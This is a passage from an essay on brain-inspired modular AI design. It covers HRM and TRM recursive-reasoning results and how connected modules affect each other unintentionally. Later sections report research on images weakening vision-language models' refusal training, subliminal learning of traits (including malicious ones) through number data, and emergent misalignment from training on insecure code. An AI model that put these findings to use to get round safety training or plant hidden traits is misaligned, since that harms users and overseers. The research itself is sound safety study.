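The outer loop did help, and it is a form of feedback, one of the three brain-inspired principles that Wang and colleagues listed. But repetition is a very general idea that computer scientists had already used in transformers, and it doesn't require dividing a system into regions. The part of HRM that most resembled a brain's layout contributed little on these puzzles.

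### Removing the hierarchy

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025), which introduced the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), dropped the biological argument. It reinterpreted HRM's slow state as the current answer and the fast state as scratch work. A single two-layer network updates both, and its inputs include the puzzle only when it updates the scratch work, which distinguishes the two tasks. TRM scored higher than HRM on all four benchmarks: 87.4% on the sudokus, 85.3% on the mazes, 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, where HRM had scored 5%. The model had 5 million parameters for the sudokus and 7 million for the other benchmarks. ARC Prize gave the work first place in its 2025 paper awards.

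TRM differs from HRM in many ways, so the variants of TRM are more informative about which parts matter.

| Design | Networks | States | Sudokus solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 2 | 2 | 55.0% |
| TRM | 1 | 2 | 87.4% |
| TRM with separate fast and slow networks | 2 | 2 | 82.4% |
| TRM with one state | 1 | 1 | 71.9% |
| TRM with seven states | 1 | 7 | 77.6% |
| TRM with HRM's training shortcut | 1 | 2 | 56.5% |

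The last row bears most directly on biological plausibility. HRM traced errors back through only the final step of each module. Wang and colleagues defended this shortcut partly by arguing that the cortex probably learns from recent, local activity and doesn't replay its whole history. When TRM used the same shortcut instead of tracing errors through a full cycle of seven steps, its score fell by 31 points, by far the largest drop in the table.

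Separating the networks lowered the score by 5 points, but it also doubled the number of parameters, which can encourage memorisation when there are only 1,000 original puzzles. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) compared shared and separate modules with equal numbers of parameters. Having two modules made little difference overall. Sharing was better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, separation was slightly better on sudokus and a pattern-prediction task, and the two were almost equal on arithmetic.

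Working at two speeds may matter more. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, merged TRM's two states into one list of numbers and updated every number by the same rule:

$$s \leftarrow (1-a)\,s + a\,f(s, x)$$

The rate $a$ differs between positions in the list. Where $a = 1$, the new output replaces the old value. Where $a = 1/49$, the value changes slowly, averaging over dozens of steps. The system reads its answer only from the slower half. This version solved 3.8 percentage points more sudokus than a carefully tuned TRM and 8.4 points more puzzles in another pencil-puzzle set, and matched it on mazes. With a plain single state, the network solved over 99% of its training sudokus but only 52% to 57% of new ones. Glass and colleagues conclude that the slow part prevents memorisation, because a quick guess cannot reach the output directly. So one of HRM's three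 principles seems to help, but probably for a reason that has little to do with a planner directing a worker.

The planner and worker may not exist in HRM either. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) found that a looped transformer with a single state did slightly better than HRM on whole sudokus. They then altered HRM's two states while it ran. In sudoku, the slow state held the evolving solution. Freezing it early lowered accuracy by about 9 points, while freezing the fast state made almost no difference. In mazes, the fast state held the path. Replacing it with the fast state from another maze reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 points from the fourth step on, while replacing the slow state had little effect until the final readout. With the same wiring and the same difference in speed, the two states divided the work differently on each task,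 as one would expect from Béna and Goodman's small networks.

HRM doesn't seem to fail the way a careful planner would. Ren and Liu (2026) report in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* that it can fail on a puzzle with a single empty cell.

### The same design in language models

Small networks do well on puzzles with 1,000 examples, so the two-module design might look better on a larger task. *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from HRM's developers, makes this argument. Their language model has 1 billion parameters and cost about $1,500 to train. It performed competitively with open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters that had used an estimated 96 to 432 times as much computation.

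Much of this efficiency came from the training method. Most language models learn to predict every word of ordinary text. HRM-Text learned only from questions paired with answers, predicted only the answers, and could read each question in both directions at once. These changes were introduced one at a time, with equal computation for each model. The scores below are percentages on MMLU (knowledge of many academic subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH (competition problems).

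| Model with 1 billion parameters | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer predicting questions and answers | 40.6 | 48.4 | 35.4 |
| Transformer predicting answers only | 47.7 | 69.8 | 47.0 |
| The same, reading questions in both directions | 53.2 | 75.1 | 48.4 |
| HRM with the same training | 60.7 | 84.5 | 56.2 |

The new training method added 13 points on MMLU, and the architecture added another 8. An 8-point gain with equal compute is substantial and is the best result in favor of the hierarchy, though part of it again comes from repetition. On DROP, which tests reasoning about a passage, the plain transformer scored 75.3, two other designs with loops scored 76.2 and 79.9, and HRM scored 82.2.

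HRM-Text also gives a reason to keep the modules separate. A 0.6-billion-parameter model in which one module did both jobs scored about the same as HRM but needed roughly twice the computation, because each of its steps used all of its repeated layers, while each HRM step used half. This is evidence for modularity in general, since any two modules that took turns would save computation in the same way. Testing the brain-inspired part would require comparing HRM with a model whose two separate modules run equally often.

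In an independent study, *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 730 million parameters that differed in one design choice at a time. Separate high and low states made the model more complicated without reliable gains. Both states passed through a shared module, however, so this doesn't contradict the result for HRM-Text's separate modules. The most helpful change came from engineering. It divided the layers into three parts with different jobs, repeating only the middle layers and leaving the first and last ones to handle input and output. This raised the score on a set of mathematics problems from 20.8 to 32.8.

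### Modules named after brain areas

HRM copies a relation between levels of the cortex without saying which areas they are. Other systems copy a list of named functions. Webb, Mondal and Momennejad (2025), in *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*, split planning into jobs that neuroscientists associate with parts of the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead. In their Modular Agentic Planner, each module is a language model with its own instructions:

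1. A task decomposer breaks the goal into subgoals.
2. An actor proposes possible moves.
3. A monitor, modelled on the anterior cingulate cortex, checks the moves against the rules and sends illegal ones back with an explanation.
4. A predictor works out the state that each legal move would lead to.
5. An evaluator estimates how far that state is from the goal.
6. An orchestrator decides when a subgoal is complete.

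On the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with three discs, the planner solved about three-quarters of the problems, while GPT-4 on its own solved about a tenth. The planner also did better than methods that call a language model many times without giving it these roles, such as a debate between several copies. When the team removed modules one at a time, performance fell most without the monitor, because the system then made illegal moves.

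Removing modules showed that they contribute, but not that their resemblance to the brain does. A programmer who had never heard of the prefrontal cortex might well write a similar planner, since game-playing programs have for decades proposed moves, rejected illegal ones, predicted the results and scored them. The modules also exchange sentences, and nobody tested whether connections that match the anatomy work better than others. Part of the improvement came from making up for GPT-4's weaknesses. By 2025, models trained to reason at length could solve the three-disc puzzle without external modules.

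AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) went further in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* and put the brain-like roles inside a language model. They divided each layer of a small pretrained model into four experts, modelled on the brain networks for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. They first specialised the experts using a small set of examples, each labelled with the relevant expert, then trained a router to choose between them, and finally trained the whole model on a large general dataset. The experts remained specialised after this last stage. Removing the logic expert, for instance, badly damaged performance in mathematics, and a user could make the answers more social or more logical by choosing the experts directly.

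The model matched or outperformed comparable models, including one with the same four-way structure but no assigned specialities. This is good evidence that a small amount of guidance can produce specialised modules without loss of performance, which training on the task alone failed to do in Mittal and colleagues' experiments. But it doesn't show whether the brain's division of labour is better than another sensible one. Testing that would require a control whose four experts specialised in, say, science, law, fiction and computer code. The design also copies only a list of brain networks, not the connections between them, because the experts all read from and write to the same stream of numbers, as the parts of any transformer do.

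Experiments on vision, which copy the brain in finer detail, provide a stronger case for copying. Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) placed a fixed simulation of the primary visual cortex in front of ordinary image-recognition networks, and the networks became more resistant to small image changes designed to cause errors. Salatiello cites a later network that started from the measured connection patterns of the same area and performed better on unfamiliar kinds of images than convolutional networks did. In both cases the copied structure lies inside one area, where anatomists and physiologists understand unusually well what the cells do.

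### Whether better models resemble the brain more

If the brain's design were close to the best one, AI systems might be expected to become more brain-like as they improve. To measure resemblance, researchers show the same pictures or sentences to a model and to an animal or person whose brain activity they record. They fit a weighted sum of the model's internal activities to each recorded response on part of the data and use it to predict the rest. The score is

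$$\text{similarity} = \frac{r}{r_{\max}}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between predicted and recorded responses and $r_{\max}$ is the highest correlation that the noise in the recordings allows. A correlation of 0.4 with a ceiling of 0.8 gives a score of 0.5.

For some years, networks that were better at recognising objects were also better at predicting the responses of neurons in the monkey visual cortex. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, report that this trend has ended. On three benchmarks of primate vision, the networks' resemblance to primates levelled off, and in some cases fell, as they approached or passed human accuracy. They suggest that the networks now use visual strategies that primates don't.

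Results for language are more favourable. Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023) tested language models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters and found that larger ones better predicted brain scans of people listening to stories. Results also depend on whether researchers compare models with people's behaviour or with their brain activity. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) trained several hundred vision models and found that larger models kept becoming more like people in their behaviour, while their resemblance to neural recordings levelled off.

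A designer can't tell from either trend whether to copy the brain. If models grow more brain-like as they improve, ordinary training produces the resemblance without copying. If they grow less brain-like, good performance doesn't depend on the resemblance. The scores are also almost no help in choosing interfaces, because they measure how well a model's contents predict a brain area's contents, and a network that isn't divided into modules can score highly.

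HRM's makers offered a different kind of resemblance. They measured how many independent directions a module's activity varies in, using the participation ratio

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the amount of variation along direction $i$. Four equal directions give 4. If one of the four accounts for nearly all the variation, the result is close to 1. After training on sudokus, the slow module scored 90 and the fast one 30, a ratio of about 3. In the mouse cortex, higher areas also score more than lower ones, with a ratio of about 2.25. An untrained HRM showed no such difference. Wang and colleagues call the similarity striking but acknowledge that it is only a correlation. A simpler explanation is available for sudoku, because the slow state holds the solution there, and the solutions to a hundred puzzles differ in a great many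 ways. Repeating the measurement on mazes, where the fast state carries the path, would help to tell the explanations apart.

### What frontier models do without a copied layout

As far as their makers have disclosed, the leading models of late 2026 do not copy the brain's regional layout. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points. In November, METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that public models could complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. Salatiello's claim in February 2026 that AI had surpassed people only in narrow, well-defined tasks is now outdated.

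These results make it hard to defend the strongest version of the design-space argument, that engineers need the brain as a guide. They don't rule out a weaker version, that copying the brain could produce the same abilities with fewer resources, or abilities that current models lack. Its proponents now rely mainly on arguments about energy use, learning from few examples, continual learning and human-like behaviour.

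Investors have taken the weaker version seriously. In June 2026 *Wired* covered Flourish, a start-up with $500 million in funding, some of it from Jeff Bezos, and a reported valuation of $2.5 billion. According to the excerpt in Slashdot's *Jeff Bezos Is Funding a Wild Hunt for the Brain's 'Core Algorithm'*, the company wants to build an artificial brain that learns continuously and runs on 50 watts or less. A single chip in an AI training cluster uses more than 600 watts. Flourish plans to have neuroscientists run new laboratory experiments alongside its AI researchers, and its founders acknowledge that they don't yet know how to build the artificial brain.

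Brains use less energy than conventional computers, but the layout of their regions is unlikely to explain most of the difference. Brain cells send pulses only occasionally, and they store what they have learned in the same connections that do the computing, while a conventional chip spends much of its energy moving numbers to and from memory. A designer could copy every route between brain regions, run the result on ordinary chips and save no energy. Conventional systems are also getting cheaper. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year.

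Thomas Reardon, one of Flourish's founders, contrasts a language model that reads nearly everything people have written with a baby who learns English from "a couple hundred thousand utterances". This understates what children hear, which is usually millions of words a year, but the gap is still enormous. It's less clear that the brain's layout explains it. HRM learned from 1,000 puzzles, but TRM, which removes HRM's hierarchy, learned more from the same puzzles. Monty learns objects from a few views, but its built-in geometry and separate object models are enough to explain that. Children also start with whatever evolution has built in, and a wiring map records only some of that.

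Modularity's most straightforward advantage is in continual learning, which means acquiring new skills without losing old ones. If learning a new skill changes only one module, the skills stored in the others are preserved. This holds whether or not the modules correspond to brain regions, provided that the system sends each new task to the right module.

Broader proposals often promise all of these benefits together. *Towards Neurocognitive-Inspired Intelligence* (Amiri Golilarz, Al Khatib and Rahimi, 2025) matches each weakness of current AI to a brain mechanism that might repair it, such as the hippocampus for poor generalisation. The framework is conceptual, so these matches are hypotheses. *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI* (Luthra, 2026) proposes separate modules for sight, sound and language that exchange predictions through a shared space. Its experiment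 was much narrower, and found that dividing the internal features of one language model by subject made them more stable. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *NIH BRAIN Research Roadmap* (2025) also makes brain-inspired AI one of four priorities, partly because more brain-like models could help neuroscientists study the brain.

When the goal is human-like behaviour, resemblance to people is the purpose rather than a means to better performance. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that their model's choices in a set of psychology experiments followed people's at least as closely as those of comparable models did. Someone who wants to simulate the effects of a brain injury, or build a tutor that anticipates a pupil's mistakes, may reasonably accept a lower mathematics score in return. HRM's ablations are irrelevant to that designer, who needs to know whether the system fails where people do.

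## How connected modules affect each other unintentionally

Modularity helps continual learning only if changing one module doesn't affect the others, but when modules are connected, it often does. Unintended transfer occurs when one module's training or activity affects another module's function in a way the designers did not want.

The same mechanism can also produce transfer that designers want. In Taniguchi and colleagues' Neuro-SERKET, for example, spoken digits helped the system sort images of digits. If the speech recogniser had consistently confused two digits, the same connection could have led the system to confuse their images too. Cutting every path between modules therefore prevents useful transfer as well as harmful transfer.

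One module can unintentionally affect another through parameters they share, signals they exchange, or training data that one model produces for another model of the same origin.

### Training that changes shared parameters

Suppose a robot has one module that recognises objects and another that judges distances, and both take their input from the same image-processing network. Training on objects changes that network, and so changes what the distance module receives. Let $L_A$ be the error on objects and $L_B$ the error on distances. The gradients $g_A$ and $g_B$ list how fast each error rises as each shared parameter increases. Training on objects moves the shared parameters by $-\eta g_A$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and the error on distances changes by about

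$$\Delta L_B \approx -\eta\, g_A \cdot g_B$$

Suppose there are two shared parameters, with $\eta = 0.1$ and $g_A = (2, 1)$. If $g_B = (1, 0.5)$, the dot product is 2.5 and the error on distances falls by 0.25, although nobody trained the robot on distances. If $g_B = (-1, 0.5)$, the dot product is −1.5 and the error on distances rises by 0.15. The error on objects falls by 0.5 in both cases, so a developer who watches only that error can't tell which case occurred.

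The formula holds for one small step. Over thousands of steps the gradients change, so two tasks that help each other early in training may conflict later. Many training programs also rescale the step for each parameter, and the actual step then replaces $-\eta g_A$ in the formula.

Modules can also share parameters in a less obvious way. If one module sends messages to another, the receiver's error depends on the sender's parameters, even if the design assigns those parameters to the sender alone. Retraining the sender for its own task changes its messages, which can change the receiver's error.

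One remedy, known as gradient surgery, removes the conflicting part of a step. When the dot product is negative, the developer replaces $g_A$ with

$$g_A' = g_A - \frac{g_A \cdot g_B}{\lVert g_B \rVert^2}\, g_B$$

In the harmful case above, this gives $(0.8, 1.6)$. The error on distances stays the same to a first approximation, and the error on objects falls by 0.32 instead of 0.5. But learning is slower, and the developer has to keep the distance data and calculate a second gradient at every step.

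Blocking gradients is simpler. The training program treats a message as a fixed input, so the receiver's errors don't change the sender's parameters. But the sender can still change when it trains on its own task, and that can affect the receiver. To prevent this, the developer has to freeze the sender, as Bertin-Johannet and colleagues froze the pretrained networks around their workspace. A frozen sender can't adapt to its receivers, however. If Taniguchi and colleagues had frozen their image modules, those modules could not have learned from the spoken words.

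### Sharing and multitasking

Giving every function its own parameters would remove the conflict, but sharing parameters has benefits. *Efficiency of learning vs. processing* (2020) reviews evidence that networks learn faster and generalise better when tasks share representations (internal patterns of activity that stand for things). Networks also tend to develop shared representations on their own when their tasks have a common structure. The drawback of sharing arises when two tasks run at once.

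A network might use the same two units, one for "left" and one for "right", for both sights and sounds. What it learns about directions from sights then also helps it with sounds. But if a light flashes on the left while a bell rings on the right, both units become active, and the modules that point the camera and the microphone receive the same ambiguous pattern. A separate pair of units for each sense would prevent this, but the network would have to learn directions twice.

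Petri, Musslick and colleagues (2017) analysed this conflict mathematically in *Universal limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures*. They concluded that even modest reliance on shared representations strictly limits how many tasks a network can perform at once. They see the same conflict in the human brain, which does some things in parallel and others only one at a time.

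This limit differs from conflict between gradients. The network in the example may have learned both tasks perfectly and fail only when it runs them together, so testing one task at a time will miss the problem.

Developers can partly control the outcome. *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (2020) found the same trade-off in deep image-processing networks. Whether the networks shared representations was determined by whether they trained on single tasks or several at once. The paper also proposed an algorithm that adjusts this choice when the penalty for doing tasks one after another is unknown.

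A global workspace is an extreme case of sharing. Every module reads the same short list of numbers, so the modules have to take turns using it. That may suit a robot deciding which room to search, but a drone that must stay level while it listens for instructions needs a separate route for balance signals.

### Messages that carry more than their label

Modules with separate parameters still affect each other through their messages, which may leak information beyond their stated meaning. Researchers have studied this leakage most closely in concept bottleneck models, which have two modules. The sender turns an input, such as a photograph of a bird, into scores for named concepts such as "black wings". The receiver predicts the species from those scores. A person can read and correct the scores, as they could with the messages on a labelled link in a component diagram.

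In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) tested such an interface with handwritten digits. Their sender gave two scores, for "this is a 4" and "this is a 5", but they removed every 4 and 5 from the images, so the correct answer to both was always no. They then stopped training the sender and trained a receiver to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two scores. The correct answers contain no information about whether a digit is odd or even, so the receiver should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

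The sender's scores were degrees of confidence, and some digits look more like a 4 than others. The scores therefore preserved part of the arrangement of the images, and the single direction in which the images varied most was enough to separate odd from even digits with 86% accuracy. Nobody had trained the sender to tell odd from even, so blocking the receiver's gradients does not prevent leakage.

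Training the two modules together makes the problem worse. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the correct answer was "yes" when at least two of three independent facts were true, but the interface had labelled scores for only two of the facts. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a random "yes" case scores above a random "no" case, with ties counted as half. When exactly one of the two labelled facts is true, the answer depends on the missing fact. This happens in half of the "yes" cases and half of the "no" cases, so a quarter of the pairs of one "yes" and one "no" case tie, and the true values of the two labelled facts allow an AUC of at most 0.875. The model reached 0.999 because each labelled score had also come to carry information about the missing fact.

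Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define this kind of leakage with mutual information, $I$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A concept leaks information about the task if

$$I(\hat c_i;\, y) > I(c_i;\, y)$$

where $c_i$ is the concept's true value, $\hat c_i$ is the sender's score and $y$ is the correct answer to the task. They found four main causes: too little training on the concepts themselves, a message format richer than the concepts require, missing concepts, and a receiver too simple for its task. Removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 groups of models. Giving a simple receiver a task beyond its ability increased it in 7 of 9. In the latter case the sender's messages became distorted because of a weakness in the receiver, which a developer who inspected only the sender would not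 find.

In their medical example, a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, and one of the concepts it scores is the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which has no score of its own, so the grade score may come to encode signs of spread. A doctor who then corrects the grade also overwrites the information about spread, and the recommendation changes for the wrong reason.

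### What a strict interface costs

The obvious remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 and train the modules separately, with the receiver learning from the true concept values. Parisini and colleagues regard such a model as free of leakage by definition. Mahinpei and colleagues are less confident because they found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no features could together carry a surprising amount of information about an image. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) also treats leakage through binary values as weaker but real. The two positions are compatible because stray information may still cross the interface, but a receiver trained only on true values has had no chance to learn to use it.

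Letting modules share only labelled concepts lowers accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) compared two models that identified bird species using 22 concepts, too few for the task. The model restricted to those concepts was right 47.6% of the time. The model that could also send 500 unlabelled numbers was right 73.3% of the time, and its concept scores were almost as accurate as the restricted model's.

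In an extra step during the second model's training, the developer replaced the sender's concept scores with the true values and penalised any wrong answers that followed. This encourages the receiver to use the labelled scores for the concepts they name and the other numbers for everything else. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five inputs that the receiver weighted most heavily. The two models shared 4.3 of the five on average, about as many as two strict models trained from different random starts. Without the extra step, the overlap was 2.0.

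Espinosa Zarlenga calls this benign leakage, and it is probably the better choice for a designer who needs accuracy, because an open side channel is easier to deal with than information hidden inside a labelled score. But the 500 numbers have no documented meaning, so nobody could build a replacement sender from the documentation. Parisini and colleagues also warn that a popular design with similarly rich messages may be unsuitable for high-risk uses.

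*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes two simple tests for leakage. In one, the developer shuffles the concept labels among the training images, so that they carry no information about the image, and retrains the model. If accuracy is higher than the shuffled labels allow, information is getting through some other way. In the other, the developer gives the true concept values to a model trained normally. If its accuracy falls, the receiver was relying on something besides the concepts.

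Developers could apply the second test to the basal ganglia design by replacing the learned signal labelled "TD error" with a value calculated from the formula. If the actor and critic then perform worse, the link was carrying other information that they used.

### An old module with a new neighbour

A module's behaviour can change even when its parameters are frozen. In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (2024), Liu, Shang and colleagues studied three open models that each connected a vision module to a language model trained to refuse harmful requests. All three refused most of the harmful requests when they were given as text alone, but refused much less often when an image came with the text. The language model still had its safety training, but the training had less effect on the new kind of input.

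They propose that images shift the language model's internal activity away from the region in which its safety training took place. In support of this, they estimated the average shift and subtracted it while the models ran, which restored most of the refusals. Scores on ordinary questions fell by about two points at most, which suggests that the correction did not simply make the models more cautious about everything. Further safety training that included images also worked well, but it requires collecting examples and running the training. The models were small, and the result is weak evidence of how often current systems fail in this way.

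No interface specification would have listed refusal as something the vision module could affect. The module's stated job was to describe images, and it could do that well while weakening refusal elsewhere in the system.

A receiver that is still learning may instead take on a new function. Mriganka Sur's group at MIT showed this in ferrets operated on shortly after birth, in studies published between 1988 and 2000. The surgeons removed the usual targets of the nerve fibres from the eye and cut off the input from the ears. The fibres from the eye then grew into the part of the thalamus that normally relays sound. The route from there to the auditory cortex stayed in place but now carried visual activity.

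Cells in the auditory cortex came to respond to edges at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, and formed a rougher version of the visual cortex's map of those angles. The group also rerouted the input in only one half of some ferrets' brains and trained these ferrets to respond differently to lights and sounds. When only the altered half could process a light, the ferrets responded as they had learned to respond to lights, though they saw less sharply with that half. The rest of the brain evidently used the auditory cortex's new output.

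The comparison with the language model is loose, because the ferrets were so young that their brains were still forming. Still, it suggests a dilemma for designers, because a module that has stopped learning may mishandle a new kind of input, while one that keeps learning may adapt so well that it no longer does its original job. The ferret results also give a biological reason to doubt function labels on a wiring map, since the same route into the same area can support hearing or sight.

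### Traits that pass between models of common origin

Developers often build several modules from one base model because training another base model is expensive. Webb and colleagues' planner gave six roles to a language model, and AlKhamissi and colleagues built four experts from a single pretrained model. Sharing a base model can matter if one module produces training data for another.

Cloud and colleagues reported the effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. They gave a language model, the teacher, a preference for a particular animal, such as owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. The student also developed a preference for owls.

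As Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) explain in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Cloud and colleagues' theory depends on the two models starting from the same parameters. Its core takes only a few lines. Let the teacher's parameters differ from the student's by a small amount $\Delta$, and let the matrix $J$ hold the effect of each parameter on the outputs for number prompts. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference, its first step is

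$$s = \eta\, J^\top J \Delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s \cdot \Delta = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

With one output, $J = (1, 2)$ and $\Delta = (0.3, 0.1)$, the outputs differ by 0.5, the step is $\eta\,(0.5, 1.0)$ and its dot product with $\Delta$ is $0.25\eta$. Whatever the prompts are about, the student moves towards the teacher in parameter space or, at worst, perpendicular to that direction. If $\Delta$ came from a training step that taught the teacher to like owls, moving along it teaches the student the same thing. The same formula applies to two tasks with shared parameters. The student and teacher share only their starting point, but each parameter still does the same job in both, which is not guaranteed for models with different starting points.

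In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism inside two open models. Telling the teacher to love an animal shifted its internal activity in roughly one direction, and the student learned a similar shift from the numbers. When they removed that direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost nothing transferred. For four animals, including raccoons and frogs, adding the direction to the model did not change its preferences, and the students did not learn to prefer those animals either.

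Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it only with LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small addition to a model and leaving the original parameters unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters, and it usually weakened or vanished when the student's standing instructions differed between training and testing. But Tang and colleagues found transfer after training all the parameters of a small model.

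They also found it between models with different starting points. The table gives the share of students that were more likely to name the teacher's animal than any comparable student trained on neutral numbers, and the typical gain among those students.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
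| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

Building modules from different base models should therefore reduce this kind of transfer but not eliminate it. It would protect less when the student learns from the teacher's full list of probabilities instead of its written numbers. In that setting, Tang and colleagues found that transfer was not consistently stronger when the teacher and student were the same model.

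### From a text module to pictures

Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, tested whether a trait acquired this way would show up elsewhere in a modular system. The image generator Qwen-Image uses a language model to encode the user's request. Amjith and colleagues trained copies of that language model on numbers from teacher models with a preference for particular animals or colours, then put each copy in the original's place without changing the part that draws the picture.

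When asked for "My favorite cute creature", the system containing the student of a teacher with a preference for cats drew cats 8.9 percentage points more often than the original system did. Students of teachers with preferences for owls and leopards had similar effects on the pictures drawn for other vague requests. The preference had passed from teacher to student through numbers, then from the student to the pictures through the interface. The image generator was unchanged, so a developer who tested only that module would have found nothing wrong.

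Colours and artistic styles hardly appeared in the pictures, even though the students had acquired them. The generator takes the colour of a dress mainly from the word "dress", and the students' training had added a small, similar shift to every word. This shift was enough to influence the choice of animal, which depends on the whole request, but not to change a colour. Whether a trait shows depends on how the receiving module processes its messages, so replacing the image generator could expose a previously invisible trait. The topic also passed through more than the attitude towards it. Students of a teacher that hated cats drew more cats too, though the increase was smaller.

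Filtering the training data can't fix this, because the data already contained only numbers. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) proposes controlling the student's drift towards the trait during training. Amjith and colleagues instead examine the finished student, measuring how much of the change in its parameters lies along the base model's representation of each of 12,688 English words. The teacher's trait ranked first for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all of them, even when the trait was a colour that never showed in the pictures. This check takes little computation and doesn't need the training data, but it needs the base model. So far it has found simple topics, and it may miss a habit that has no short name.

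### Whether one undivided model would be safer

Unintended transfer also occurs in models that aren't divided into modules. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code and found that the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. According to *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), Turner and colleagues later produced the same effect by training models on bad medical and financial advice.

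Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the harm spreads unevenly. Some of this unevenness is predictable. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how close each test question was to the harmful training examples in the original model's internal activity. Questions closer to those examples tended to get more harmful answers from the trained model, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Rewriting the examples from advice to code, or from code to advice, without changing their content cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average.

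A modular system could contain this spread. If the code-writing module has its own parameters and developers freeze everything else, bad training examples can't change how the other modules answer medical questions. Today's mixture-of-experts models offer less protection because their experts share other layers. Wang and colleagues got the experts in EMO to specialise by subject, but training the whole model on insecure code could still change the layers that every subject uses.

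Giving modules separate parameters doesn't block the other routes by which one can affect another. The module can still send insecure code to a planner that uses it without checking. Its outputs could also pass traits to a sibling module that trains on them, and those traits may be harmful. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* studies malicious responses passed on through numbers, as well as a preference for owls.

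Another drawback of isolating modules is that it can keep good training from spreading. A single model that learns to refuse harmful requests in one subject may also refuse them in others, but developers might have to train each isolated module separately. The vision-language models show what can happen when this training doesn't carry over. Li and colleagues' result also suggests that a boundary between modules would prevent the most harm where two functions have similar internal representations. Those functions probably also gain the most from sharing, so the boundary would block the most benefit there too.

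On balance, modules make the problem more manageable if someone checks the interfaces, because developers can list the connections between modules and test each one, which they can't do with an undivided model. It is still unclear whether modular systems are less affected. To find out, researchers would need to train a modular and an undivided system of equal ability on the same harmful examples and compare them on every function.

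### Testing every function

Developers can find unexpected effects by disabling one module at a time and measuring everything the system does. If disabling the object module also makes the robot worse at finding its way, navigation depends on that module in a way the design's diagram may not show. Developers can find the effects of training by leaving every module on and repeating all the measurements after each update.

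Measuring only the function that was meant to change isn't enough. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measures how a teacher's trait affects many possible traits in the student, and finds that a student can acquire a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own. Similarly, when Amjith and colleagues compared students' answers with the base model's, they found that students of an eagle-loving teacher gained more on "hawk" than on "eagle".

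The number of measurements grows quickly. A system with ten modules and 20 functions needs 200 scores if developers disable one module at a time. Disabling every pair of modules as well, to catch cases in which one module covers for another, adds 900. Checking whether functions interfere when they run together means testing another 190 pairs. The scores also depend on what replaces the disabled module's output, as Han and colleagues found when they compared ways of silencing neurons.

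Disabling a module can't reveal leakage, because it removes the labelled message and the hidden information together. Only a substitute message with the correct labelled content can separate them. A developer who can't run every test could measure each function on its own after every update, and run the paired tests only on modules that share parameters, exchange messages or come from the same base model.

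## How neuroscience changes, and which parts of a design each change reaches

Developers don't control when neuroscientists revise the account of the brain that a module copies. Some revisions would require developers to rewrite one component, and others would require them to redraw the diagram. The table sorts revisions by what they would change in the anatomical graph (the BIF) or the functional diagrams (the HCDs) of a brain reference architecture (BRA).

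| What neuroscientists revise | What changes in the BRA | What developers may have to rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| A detail inside one module | how one component computes its output | that component |
| The meaning of a signal | the label on a link | the sender and every receiver |
| The existence of a connection | an arrow in the BIF | the components at either end, if an HCD uses the arrow |
| The boundaries between modules | the circuits themselves | the module, its neighbours and the links between them |

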